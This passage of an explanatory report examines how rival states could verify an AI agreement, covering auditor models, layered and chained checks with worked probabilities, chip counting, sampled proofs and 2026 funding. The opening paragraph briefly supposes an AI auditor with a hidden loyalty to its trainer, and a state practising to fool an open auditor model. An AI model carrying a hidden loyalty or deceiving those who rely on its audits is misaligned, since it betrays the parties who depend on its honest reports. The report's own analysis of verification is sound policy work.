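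State A and State B would still have to choose a model that both trust. With an open model, both could inspect the weights, but State A could practise on its own copy until it found a way to fool the model. A secret model would be harder to practise against but could have a hidden loyalty to whoever trained it. Each state could instead bring its own AI auditor, as each brings its own cluster in Cankaya's design. Using separate clusters works for exact replay because honest clusters produce identical results. But honest AI auditors would often disagree on open questions, and every disagreement would block the result and start an investigation.

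### Layers and chains

Adding a second method can make a verification system stronger or more fragile, depending on what it checks. Suppose that three methods all look for the same violation, and each misses it 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, State A escapes all three with a probability of

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that the conclusion depends on three things all being true: State A's proof is sound, the committed model is the one in use, and the test was suitable. If each has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one fails is

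1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, or 49 percent.

The first arrangement consists of layers and the second is a chain, though a chain can look like layers when its safeguards are listed. For example, if a proof, a network tap and a register of chips each cover a different requirement, none can make up for another's failure.

Even real layers lose most of their value if they share a weakness. Suppose that each of the three methods still misses 20 percent of violations, but half of those misses happen because State A has recruited the guards who protect all three. State A then escapes with a probability of

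0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1/0.9)³ ≈ 0.101, or 10 percent.

This is more than 12 times the figure for independent layers. A fourth method protected by the same guards would hardly help, because the chance can't fall below 10 percent. Shared chips, code or AI models have the same effect. Cankaya therefore wants the three clusters to use different suppliers and as little common code as possible. The clusters still have to follow the same specification to produce identical results, so a mistake in the specification would affect all of them.

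Adding verification methods helps State B but also increases the risk to State A. If three methods each have an independent 5 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent. The chance of a false alarm grows in the same way. Adding a check that doesn't require access to the secrets, such as staff interviews, avoids some of this added risk.

### Inspection, proofs or a mixture

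Simple inspection has a strong record. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors counted missiles and watched factory gates without advanced mathematics. States could write an AI agreement that similar methods could verify. D has 50,000 chips and can do 1.6 × 10^26 operations a quarter. If State A kept only 31,000 chips there, D could not complete a run of 10^26 operations within the quarter, and inspectors could verify the limit by counting chips. State A would lose 38 percent of D's capacity but could keep its weights and code secret. Political leaders would also find the result easy to understand.

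The method fails when the agreement covers what the chips are used for. Cankaya argues that inspectors can learn little from totals, such as the number of operations used in training, about whether a state runs only approved models or avoids forbidden uses. Inspectors also can't confirm by counting chips that the deployed model is the one that passed State A's test. So whether simple inspection is enough depends mostly on what the states want to limit.

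Others put more hope in proofs that need less computing. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* calls real-time proofs of a frontier model's replies increasingly plausible in the coming years. Proving only a sample of replies makes proofs useful even sooner. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 GPUs could set aside 100 to prove random replies from a 13-billion-parameter model at zkLLM's speed from 2024. If a day passed without a failed proof, State B could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. At 17 billion requests a day, that would leave room for almost five million violations, so the method could expose a large service run in secret but not a few dangerous questions.

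Other methods would still be needed even if proofs took less computation. In Cankaya's design, proofs are "plan B", a possible replacement for the sealed room, because State B's machines would no longer have to handle State A's data, but the taps, guards and inspections would remain. To match recorded traffic perfectly, the proofs would also have to reproduce the chips' exact rounding, which is still an unsolved problem.

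The AViD workshop concluded that meaningful assurance would probably require several approaches with different weaknesses. Its organisers doubt that attestation alone could withstand a state that controls the building, and think outside measurements, such as power use, could usefully supplement it. State A's full claim needs a mix of approaches because different evidence has to show what D computed, which model it used and what else it did.

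A system that combines auditors, proofs and hardware has more parts to build, inspect and repair, and nobody has tested a complete one between rival states. Each extra part gives State A another excuse for a mismatch and State B another possible way to spy. A combined system is therefore easiest to justify when each part fills a gap in the others or provides a second check that can still work if the first fails.

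### What the 2026 programmes fund

Public money for institutional auditors is growing. In October 2026 Britain announced about $160 million in extra funding for its AI Security Institute, which regularly evaluates advanced models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes this as part of an effort to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring AI. *AI needs trust* (Lowy Institute, 2026) proposes that Australia provide verification for AI arms control. In the United States, companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own external auditors.

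Research funders are supporting the technical parts. The workshop's organisers offered small, quick grants for work on its topics, including enclaves, proofs, re-execution and sensors. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field. RAND and two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, were hiring engineers to build prototypes. Amodo is working on network taps and ways to verify that a machine's memory has been wiped.

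Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Rowstron works, was offering funding through two related programmes, Scaling Trust and Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the Safeguarded AI teams include experts in formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that software or hardware meets its specification. Formal verification could help make the small devices in Cankaya's design trustworthy.

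The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, invited proposals on verification and evaluation and offered $10,000 for each winning idea, plus help finding funding and a team to carry it out. Its researchers also want government support for verification. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists faster development of verification technology among seven areas for action, alongside diplomacy. They looked for policies that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research is not dangerous.

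Proofs and attestation can also attract commercial funding, because companies want to know that nobody has tampered with their models. The workshop's list of opportunities doesn't include mutual inspection, which has no such customers, or any work on how rival states should decide whether a mismatch is a fault or a violation.
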